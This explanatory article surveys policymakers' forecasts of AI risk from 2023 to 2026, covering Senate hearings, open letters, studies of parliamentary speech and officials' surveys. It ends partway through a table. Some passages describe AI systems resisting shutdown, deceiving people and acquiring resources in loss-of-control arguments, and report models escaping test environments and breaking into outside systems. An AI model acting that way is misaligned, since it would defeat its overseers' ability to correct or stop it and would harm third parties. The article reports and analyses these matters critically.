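# Policymakers' speculation about future risks from more capable generative AI

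## What future AI risks did policymakers describe, and how did the discussion begin?

Since late 2022, legislators, officials and the experts who advise them have forecast harms that more capable AI models might cause. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released that November, prompted these forecasts. Within months, United States senators were discussing manipulated elections, mass unemployment, engineered pandemics and machines that resist shutdown, often referring to abilities that models at the time did not have. Two public statements and two Senate hearings between March and July 2023 set out the forecasts in their now familiar form.

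### Why bigger models invited predictions

A generative model is an AI system that learns patterns from large amounts of data and then produces text, images, code or other output. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) contrasts these models with systems that classify things, such as facial recognition software, or make decisions, such as the software in an automated vehicle.

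In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist explained to senators how text-generating AI works. A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is. For example, "happy birthday" is common and "happy under" is rare. The model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. A model that uses only the previous three words writes fairly grammatical sentences that don't develop a point. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about 3,000 and could sustain an argument over many paragraphs. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn input into output. Training made a vast number of small changes to these parameters, gradually improving the model's predictions. People then wrote sample conversations for it to imitate and ranked its answers, which made it more polite and reduced but did not eliminate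 its dangerous advice.

Engineers do not write the rules of a generative AI system by hand. They can inspect every number inside it and still not know why it gives a particular answer, and they cannot list all its abilities in advance. For example, models that learned to predict text turned out to be able to do arithmetic and write computer programs. The Congressional Research Service calls these emergent abilities, meaning capabilities that appear as models grow and that developers and users did not anticipate.

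If the last increase in size brought surprises, the next one might too, and the increases were coming fast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the pace in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling yearly. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power used for training was growing between nearly sixfold and twentyfold a year.

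But that product measures what goes into a model, and inferring any particular skill from it requires a further assumption. Emergent abilities make this harder, because developers who did not foresee that a text predictor would write software are badly placed to say whether its successor will help someone make a pathogen. Russell himself doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. He pointed out that language models still failed at adding long numbers after seeing millions of examples.

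### Speculation and present harm

Speculation here means a claim about a harm that nobody has yet observed and that would depend on abilities models lack or have not yet shown. Calling a claim speculation does not imply that it is true or false. A present harm is a recorded harm caused by AI systems in use.

Witnesses at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 described both an actual harm and possible future risks (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, which published the hearing in full). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, told senators that a chatbot had falsely accused a real law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and suggested special rules for any model that could help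 create "novel biological agents", but he did not allege that any model had done either.

Senators did not always separate current harms from future risks. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, listed harms from generative AI "even in its current form" and insisted that job losses were not speculative. His evidence, that IBM was "potentially laying off 7,800 people", was itself a forecast.

### From the pause letter to the July hearing

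The first of the two public statements was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that drew hundreds of prominent signatures on 29 March, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which Fortune (2023) described as among the most vocal in calling for AI regulation. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and they also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open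 Letter* (2023), the institute added that it was not seeking a ban on AI research as a whole or on products already on the market.

Much of the letter's case consists of questions about whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate all the jobs, to build nonhuman minds that might replace people, and to "risk loss of control of our civilization." These questions don't commit anyone to a view of how or when such harms would happen, which may have made the letter easier to sign. It has 31,810 signatures.

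No general pause followed, and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "Nobody's pausing." Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred audits and safety tests. Marcus said he had signed the call for a pause "spiritually, not literally." He wanted to hold back the release of systems to a hundred million people without outside review.

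The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the May hearing. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading words written by ChatGPT. He then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. The demonstration was effective because listeners had already heard the imitation and had to imagine only a different message.

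He and Hawley, the senior Republican, had three witnesses before them:

- Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, a monitoring agency with power to recall products, and money for safety research.
- Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk and to leave the underlying technology alone. She saw no need for a new agency.

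The hearing touched only briefly on the most distant fears. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, though he named none at that point. Near the end, Marcus observed that the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", and Altman thought it was appropriate to emphasize current ones.

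Two weeks later the emphasis shifted to existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at release. The signatories include Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a sitting member of Congress, Ted Lieu. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

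The sentence does not request a policy, give a probability or explain how extinction would come about. Its organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to let experts see how many others shared the worry. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers and executives took the risk seriously, but weak evidence of its size, since a signature adds no data. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued by analogy with the conversations that nuclear scientists needed to have before the atomic bomb existed. The press release also called for action on existing harms.

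Blumenthal's position had shifted by the time the subcommittee met again on 25 July. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said the people he spoke to were riveted by the "science fiction image" of an out-of-control device that could copy itself and perhaps create viruses that could cause a pandemic. He told the three witnesses, all of whom had signed the May statement, that their written testimony reinforced these nightmares.

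Amodei grouped the risks by when they might arise. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, were already present or imminent. Long-term risks came from autonomous systems that might threaten humanity as a whole, and he thought these too abstract for lawmakers to address directly. He asked the senators to focus on the next two to three years, and especially on biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether models could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed for a biological attack. They found that current models could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

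Amodei's forecast combined an experiment with a trend line, and most of the alarm came from the trend line. He described the experiment only in outline and offered private briefings to senators who wanted more, so the public could not check it. Few others had set a deadline for their forecasts, but he did, and it passed in July 2026. He asked for tighter security for chips and models, compulsory testing of new models before release, and funding for research on measuring what models can do. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) shows that the warning about biological attacks drew the most attention.

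In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio, who directs Mila, recalled that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach broadly human levels of competence. The three shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions* that Bengio told the hearing this could happen within "a few years or decades" and called a five-year timeline really worrisome. He said the right regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue" AI by a factor of 100, but he gave no starting probability, so the figure is more a sign of his confidence in regulation than a measurement. He asked for limits on access to powerful systems and criminal penalties for counterfeiting people.

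Russell explained how loss of control could happen, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them. He argued that a machine given a badly specified goal will pursue it anyway. A sufficiently capable machine could also prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people, because each of these helps it succeed. He thought language models increased the risk because they learn by imitating human writing and may absorb human goals that nobody can inspect. The argument depends on machines that plan well over long periods, which Russell said existing language models could not do. He asked for a regulatory agency, a dependable way to shut down any system, and the removal from the market of systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

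### Five families of forecast

Most of the fears in the letter, the statement and the two hearings fall into five families.

| Forecast risk | Supposed path to harm |
|---|---|
| Elections | Campaigns or foreign states use models to produce tailored falsehoods in bulk, and voters act on them or stop trusting anything. |
| Jobs | Models do paid tasks more cheaply than people, and employers cut posts faster than new work appears. |
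| Biological and cyber attacks | Models supply expertise that attackers lack, so more people can spread a disease or break into computer systems. |
| Loss of control | A capable system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend and resists correction or shutdown. |
| Concentration of power | Only a few companies or states can afford the best models, and they gain lasting influence over markets, beliefs and governments. |

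Senators from both parties raised concerns about the concentration of power. Booker said in May that it was "really terrifying" how few companies already affected so many lives, and he noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Marcus warned of technocracy combined with oligarchy, in which a handful of firms shape what people believe through systems whose training data outsiders cannot see. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, Hawley said the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of "one or two or three corporations" that were practically governments themselves. Amodei said that rapid gains in science and engineering could shift the balance of power between nations.

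The concern that a few companies would dominate AI was partly based on observation. Altman agreed in May that few companies would be able to train frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, because of the resources required. The Congressional Research Service later reported estimates that training a large model costs millions to tens of millions of dollars. It also reported some analysts' view that such costs would separate big technology firms from universities and start-ups. What the few companies would do with their position, and whether they would keep it, was speculation. Altman expected businesses building on other companies' models to spread the benefits. Booker replied that he had heard similar promises about earlier technologies and seen them fail "time and time again". Models that anyone can download also weaken the forecast that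 a few companies will dominate, at least when those models come close to the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, that the research service described as advanced.

Remedies for the other risks could make the concentration of power worse. Altman saw a safety benefit in having fewer developers at the frontier, since regulators would have fewer to watch. Marcus warned that heavy rules could keep out small companies while achieving little else. A senator who feared both a home-made pathogen and a corporate oligarchy had reason to want model-building limited to a few firms and also reason to want it open to many, and neither hearing resolved that conflict. The worry was still present in March 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published a declaration warning that the race to replace people with AI would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions".

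In late 2024, companies began releasing successors to GPT-4 known as reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and try different strategies. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2025 that these models still made frequent mistakes. In August 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5, the model that Altman had told senators the company was not yet training.

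## How often do legislators speak of future risks, and who shapes what they say?

Legislatures rarely hold hearings about rogue AI or home-made pathogens. Across 33 national parliaments, between 1% and 2% of speeches mention AI, and the researchers who have classified those speeches focused mostly on jobs, ethics or economic growth. Estimating how often legislators talk about future catastrophe therefore means combining evidence from studies of other topics.

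### Counting the speeches

The political scientists Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, gathered 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI or automation. From these, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 5,317 that connected the technology to work, about one in 285 of all the speeches gathered. Without seeing the speaker's party, the model also recorded whether the speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model agreed with a person about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches, and with a second person on 85.8% of 190 deliberately difficult ones.

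Legislators' attention to AI grew quickly from a low base. The keyword search matched 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these matches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to a little under 0.6%.

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% fell under enablement and investment, which covers infrastructure, public funding and help for firms that adopt AI. Regulation and restriction, which ranges from workers' rights over automated decisions to moratoria, made up 21.8%. Training made up 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income, made up 2.3%. Parties disagreed most about whether AI threatens work. The percentages in the table are shares of the speeches that took a clear view on that question, and one speech can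 count as both threat and opportunity.

| Party family | How its speakers describe AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment |
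| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives, radical right | An opportunity in roughly 80–86%, a threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |

Radical-right speakers talk about competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, much as conservatives do. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation lean towards radical-right parties, which gives those parties a reason to warn about AI and jobs instead. Parties in government are somewhat more positive about AI than parties in opposition, though the study can't show that taking office causes the difference.

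Hardly anyone proposes compensation for people who would lose jobs or income to AI. This is also odd, because those losses make up 53.1% of the content when speakers describe AI as a threat to work. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large, stable group of losers for parties to organise around. Another possibility is that many lawmakers find it easier to talk about mass unemployment than to fund a response to it.

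None of this measures speech about pandemics, extinction or loss of control. The keyword search found about 14,000 speeches outside the category of AI and work, but the study did not sort them by subject. It also covers only full sittings of lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, which excludes the 2023 Senate hearings. A count based on these speeches would miss most of the best-known American speculation about AI, because senators voiced it in committee.

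### More talk, but not always different talk

ChatGPT's release led legislators to talk more about AI. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used automated text analysis and close reading to compare debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after the release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Each legislature emphasised different aspects of AI. American legislators stressed defence, Singaporean legislators stressed innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. Swiss legislators said little about AI, and mostly discussed rules.

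However, the "ethics and regulation" category includes speeches about biased hiring software as well as speeches about machines that escape control, so the surge is not good evidence that legislators became more worried about catastrophe.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives about AI stayed much the same after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (This CAIS is a German institute for internet research, not the Center for AI Safety.) Both before and after the release, the documents presented AI as something governments could control through coordinated regulation, with heroes and beneficiaries who fit that narrative. This is consistent with the surge that Suter and colleagues found, since members can repeat the same narratives more often.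 The Parliament was already working on the AI Act, which it passed in March 2024, so it had a settled way of talking about AI when ChatGPT was released.

In German politics, too, people tend to put AI into familiar categories. Lemke, Trein and Varone's *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (2024) analysed 6,421 statements by parties, interest groups, scientists and officials in parliamentary debates, consultations and newspapers. Most speakers treated AI as a matter of innovation policy. Consumer protection, labour and education got less attention.

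A Swedish study comes closest to separating speculation from present harm. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three academics sorted them by hand. They classified a piece as short-term risk if its main argument concerned a concrete, current problem, and as long-term risk if it concerned hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. They found 31 short-term pieces, 11 long-term ones and 32 whose main argument was not about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT, but short-term warnings increased much faster.

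Swedish politicians wrote none of the 11 opinion pieces about long-term risk. They wrote three about short-term risk and at least nine that did not centre on risk. The paper credits politicians with 14 pieces, but its breakdown by risk accounts for only 12. Academics wrote eight of the long-term pieces. None of those academics were computer scientists, and one mathematician wrote four of the eight. With so few pieces, one person can account for a large part of a national debate about extinction. The study covers opinion pages, not parliamentary debates, so it can't rule out that the same politicians were more pessimistic in parliament.

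American legislators also seem to raise immediate problems first. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Newsday reported, one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images of real people. A third raised energy use and the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. The concern closest to loss of control came from John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, who worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion.

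The only attempt to survey all of Congress on this subject is rough. *What Washington says about AGI*, posted in January 2026, used one language model to search the web for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. It names about 20 of the 535 members as taking artificial general intelligence seriously. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. Of the members named, roughly half are Republicans, and about a third are interested mainly in beating China to the technology rather than in its dangers. Those most worried about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, though the writer admits that the graph showing this "looks mostly like noise".

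Models did both the searching and the scoring, and the writer only spot-checked the results. The method also captures only statements a search engine can find, so it counts a senator who worries in private as unconcerned. The quotations are still useful. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying machine learning, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore, a reason to act that doesn't depend on whether the disaster is likely.

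### What officials expect when someone asks

Surveys can capture the views of officials who would never give a speech on AI. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The polling organisation drew a new random sample each year, so the results show how views changed across the group, but not whether individual officials changed their minds.

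Asked about the years 2025 to 2050, large majorities expected harm:

- 83% thought AI would increase surveillance, and 69% thought it would increase misinformation.
- 56% expected a higher probability of war between great powers, and 53% a weaker American democracy.
- 48% expected fewer local jobs, against 17% who expected more.

These forecasts are bleak, but they concern familiar problems getting worse. The questionnaire covered 17 possible effects but not extinction or loss of control, so the officials could not say whether they feared either. Asked about AI's overall impact up to 2100, 35% gave a negative answer in 2022 and 55% did in 2023. That question was also the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the increase.

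Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The two parties' officials had similar expectations of what AI would do and differed mainly on remedies. A majority rejected only one proposal, a universal basic income (58% to 24%), while 76% favoured retraining. That fits the parliamentary record, where training is about nine times as common a response as compensation. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the growing support for regulation, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other events of the same year.

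Just over half of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. National politicians were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes a YouGov poll in which 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports a later poll of more than 100 MPs, 67% of whom were uncomfortable with a present problem, the spread of AI-generated content. In Ohio, 40 state legislators answered a poll in March 2026. Most used AI in their work, but confusion persisted about how to regulate it and who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

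Security specialists appear far more alarmed. On 2 September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, published a survey of 111 current and former officials and other national security professionals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). In the institute's discussion of the results, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

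This survey is weak evidence about legislators. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that only 17% of respondents, or about 19 people, had ever worked in or for Congress, and that 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. These respondents may know more about the risks, but they may also have entered the field because they were worried. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

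### The witness table

If most legislators feel uninformed, whoever informs them has a lot of influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) makes the fullest argument that technology companies have used that influence. Rachel Leach studied the six AI hearings that the Senate's privacy and technology subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the two in May and July 2023. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then reviewed about 15 hours of testimony for recurring ideas.

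Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. The second is that its development is inevitable, so trying to slow it is pointless. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building a technology that carries American values and that hampering them would help China.

Leach concludes that senators often dropped witnesses' caveats and treated their claims as proven. In May 2023, Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do these things. In July, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.

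The Blumenthal example fits Leach's claim. Her example from Senator Dick Durbin fits less well, because he kept some of the doubt by speaking of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it. Leach also doesn't count how many qualifications were kept or dropped, so "often" is her judgement from reading the transcripts.

These examples are about promised benefits. They don't show that senators exaggerate dangers in the same way, although it would be surprising if they exaggerated only benefits. On dangers, Leach objects that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider slowing development, even though Altman feared that his industry might do the world significant harm and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away. In her view, the belief in inevitability had ruled out slowing down before anyone discussed it.

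Leach's evidence is weaker on who influenced whom. She quotes an executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the worry about Chinese values at the first hearing, while the start-up executive she quotes against the "Chinese model" spoke at the fifth. Industry may well have given senators these ideas earlier, through lobbying or the press, but the hearings alone can't show that, and senators had reason to see China as a rival without industry's prompting.

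The witness list is also less one-sided than Leach's summary suggests. She writes that industry representatives overwhelmingly dominated, with ten out of sixteen participants, but her own appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them worked for technology companies and had no other affiliation in her table. The total rises to ten with Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she classes as both academic and industry, and to 13 with people who had left the industry. Critics in that last group should not be counted as industry representatives, because they opposed the industry's positions. Most of the witnesses at the final hearing had left the industry, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google.

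Leach openly draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes's view that power includes shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's view that beliefs about progress can hide a technology's political effects. She also follows the linguist Emily Bender, who regards much talk of AI's abilities as hype. Leach looked for industry's framing of the public interest because these ideas led her to expect it. She also holds that language models only copy patterns and never learn. A reader who doesn't share that premise can accept her account of what senators believed and still doubt that all of it was a misunderstanding.

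A June 2025 House hearing on competition with China is a better example of legislators taking up a claim about danger. Mark Beall, who represented an AI advocacy group, told members that the United States was in two races, one against China for commercial dominance and one toward superintelligence, which set "humanity against time and our own creation". Beall (2025) supported the point mainly by citing other people's fears, including those of Nobel laureates who warn of existential risk and AI developers who buy remote bunkers.

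Members responded strongly. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, telling Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats "right now". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, guessed that what members had heard had "scared the hell out of" many of them. Beall's testimony included no experiment or probability estimate, and Tokuda's "right now" went further than a warning about systems that did not yet exist.

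At the same hearing, a legislator rather than a witness supplied one of the images. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that the film's rogue army was a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He took his picture of loss of control from a Hollywood film and his adversary from the committee's own subject.

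Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also testified, and was criticised for playing down the danger. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, credits Clark with many helpful statements but says he "constantly pulled back from the brink" and emphasised lesser concerns. This charge depends on a guess about what Clark privately believed, which outsiders can't check, but it doesn't fit well with the common criticism that AI firms always talk up catastrophe to make their products sound powerful.

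Advocates and academics feed legislators material as well. The British MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a campaign group, for help in preparing, along with the author of a book called *Driven to Extinction*, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025). In American states, expert voices mattered well before ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined case studies of state AI laws with a survey from late 2021 and early 2022. They found that sponsors won votes from both parties partly by bringing in academics whom neither side saw as an opponent. Lobbying later became more coordinated and the agreement narrower. (The survey itself is thin, with 129 replies from 7,355 legislators.)

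Industry may be more disciplined in its messaging than advocates and academics. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a journey and a race, while advocates and academics switched between many metaphors. A single message repeated for years is probably easier for a busy legislator to remember, but this consistency doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded.

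### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic after four months, prompted the most visible shift in Congress's mood. On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he gave up his equity in the company. Several current Anthropic employees backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within the next few years.

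Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Others promoted bills, including ones to require a "kill switch" and to ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for prudence and said "we need AI to flourish".

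The people who control the agenda did much less. Solender found no sign that Republican leaders thought the matter was urgent, and the House had only four sitting days left before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson was planning a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to take up in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff from learning about AI.

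Coxon's post made a claim about what AI developers believe, and his colleagues confirmed that they believed it. The post contained no new experiment or leaked document. The confirmations are informative, but they came from a few employees of one company, not from "the people building AI" as a whole. Their sincerity, like the signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, is weak evidence of the size of the risk. Coxon gave up equity, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting Anthropic's products.

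Senator Bernie Sanders used the post to argue for a pause and a ban, stressing that "the very people building this technology" had admitted it could threaten humanity's future, Common Dreams reported. His argument resembles the way lawyers give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker's own interests, and such an admission is a good reason to believe that the fear is genuine.

Coxon was also speaking to people who were already alarmed. A month earlier, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led 18 members of Congress in asking Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). The signatories cited incidents in which models had left their test environments and broken into outside systems. They called these serious in themselves but also possibly "the canary in the coal mine",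 and urged Congress to act before "a much larger catastrophe". They were inferring a future risk from past incidents, and critics can examine that inference. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, likewise identified the cyber incidents as a source of concern in both parties about losing control of frontier models.

Sanders then called a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers he invited were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. At the May 2023 hearing, two of the three witnesses were company executives.

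### How far industry steers the discussion

The claim that industry shapes what legislators say is most convincing for talk of enormous benefits, the race with China and the idea that nobody can stop AI. Companies have an obvious interest in all three, and Leach and Stone both found company representatives repeating such themes. But many legislators also had their own reasons to agree. Suter and colleagues found that defence was the characteristic American concern, and governments everywhere like to announce investment.

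The charge is much weaker for warnings of catastrophe. Altman and Dario Amodei helped bring extinction and engineered pandemics into congressional discussion, and a company that asks for licensing may hope to keep smaller rivals out. But Bengio and Stuart Russell gave similar warnings from universities, Hinton had left Google before he became a regular critic of the industry, and Coxon and Saunders had also left their companies. Companies also disagreed about what Congress should do. If the warnings were a campaign to exaggerate the danger, all these people would have to be either taking part in it or deceived by it.

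Industry's indirect influence is harder to escape. People listened to Coxon because he had worked at Anthropic, however briefly, and Sanders's whole argument depended on the authority of people who build AI. Companies hold most of the information about their newest models and employ many of the people who understand them, so even their fiercest critics often learned what they know as employees. Legislators who don't consult executives may still depend on what the companies chose to measure and disclose.

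People who are independent of AI companies can still have other interests. The Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter and supported the survey of security professionals published six days before Coxon's post, and its co-founder, Tegmark, was due to brief the Senate. The institute's involvement doesn't make the warnings false, but senators who treated the letter, the survey and the briefing as three independent warnings would have overestimated how many separate sources were behind them.

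## What separates a forecast of harm from evidence of harm?

Reporting a harm requires showing that it happened and that an AI system helped cause it, while forecasting one requires arguing that several things will go wrong one after another, most of which haven't happened yet.

### A chain of four links

The claim that a future model will help someone carry out a devastating attack depends on several conditions. A model has to gain the necessary ability by some date. Someone has to want to use it for an attack and be able to do so (in a forecast of loss of control, the model itself acts). The safeguards have to fail, and the attempt has to cause the predicted harm.

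The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the chance that the ability arrives is 0.5, the chance that someone then tries to use it is 0.5, the chance that the safeguards fail is 0.2, and the chance that harm follows is 0.1. The chance of the whole sequence is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Any of those four numbers would be hard to defend against someone who preferred a different one. If each link can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the answer ranges from 0.01% (if all four are 0.1) to about 66% (if all four are 0.9), with the highest answer more than 6,500 times the lowest.

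A probability of doom, meaning one person's single estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is therefore not very informative unless the person also gives the steps behind it. Two people can agree on the figure and disagree about what to do. One might think the ability to cause harm and an attempt to use it are almost certain (0.9 each), give safeguards a 0.1 chance of failing, and put the chance of harm after that at 0.6. The product is 4.9%. Another might think the ability and the attempt are unlikely (0.3 each), give safeguards a 0.9 chance of failing, and also put the chance of harm at 0.6, which again gives 4.9%. The first would spend money on maintaining safeguards, while the second would try to stop companies from building the ability at all.

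Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. People who estimate the steps separately can easily get this wrong, because the steps may not be independent. A model that can plan an attack may also be good at getting around safeguards. If the chance that safeguards fail in those cases is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the total triples to 1.5%. Dependence can also reduce the risk, for example if a frightening demonstration leads companies to strengthen their safeguards.

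The estimate also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. A sceptic who splits it into ten steps and gives each a generous-sounding probability of 0.7 gets less than 3%. Splitting an event into more steps shouldn't make it less likely, but the estimate will fall unless the sceptic raises the probability of each step. A chain also describes only one route to disaster over one period. A 0.5% risk that recurs every year comes to about 5% over a decade, and there may be several routes.

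### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Used mainly for | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Present harm | That a harm happened, and often how | How common the harm is |
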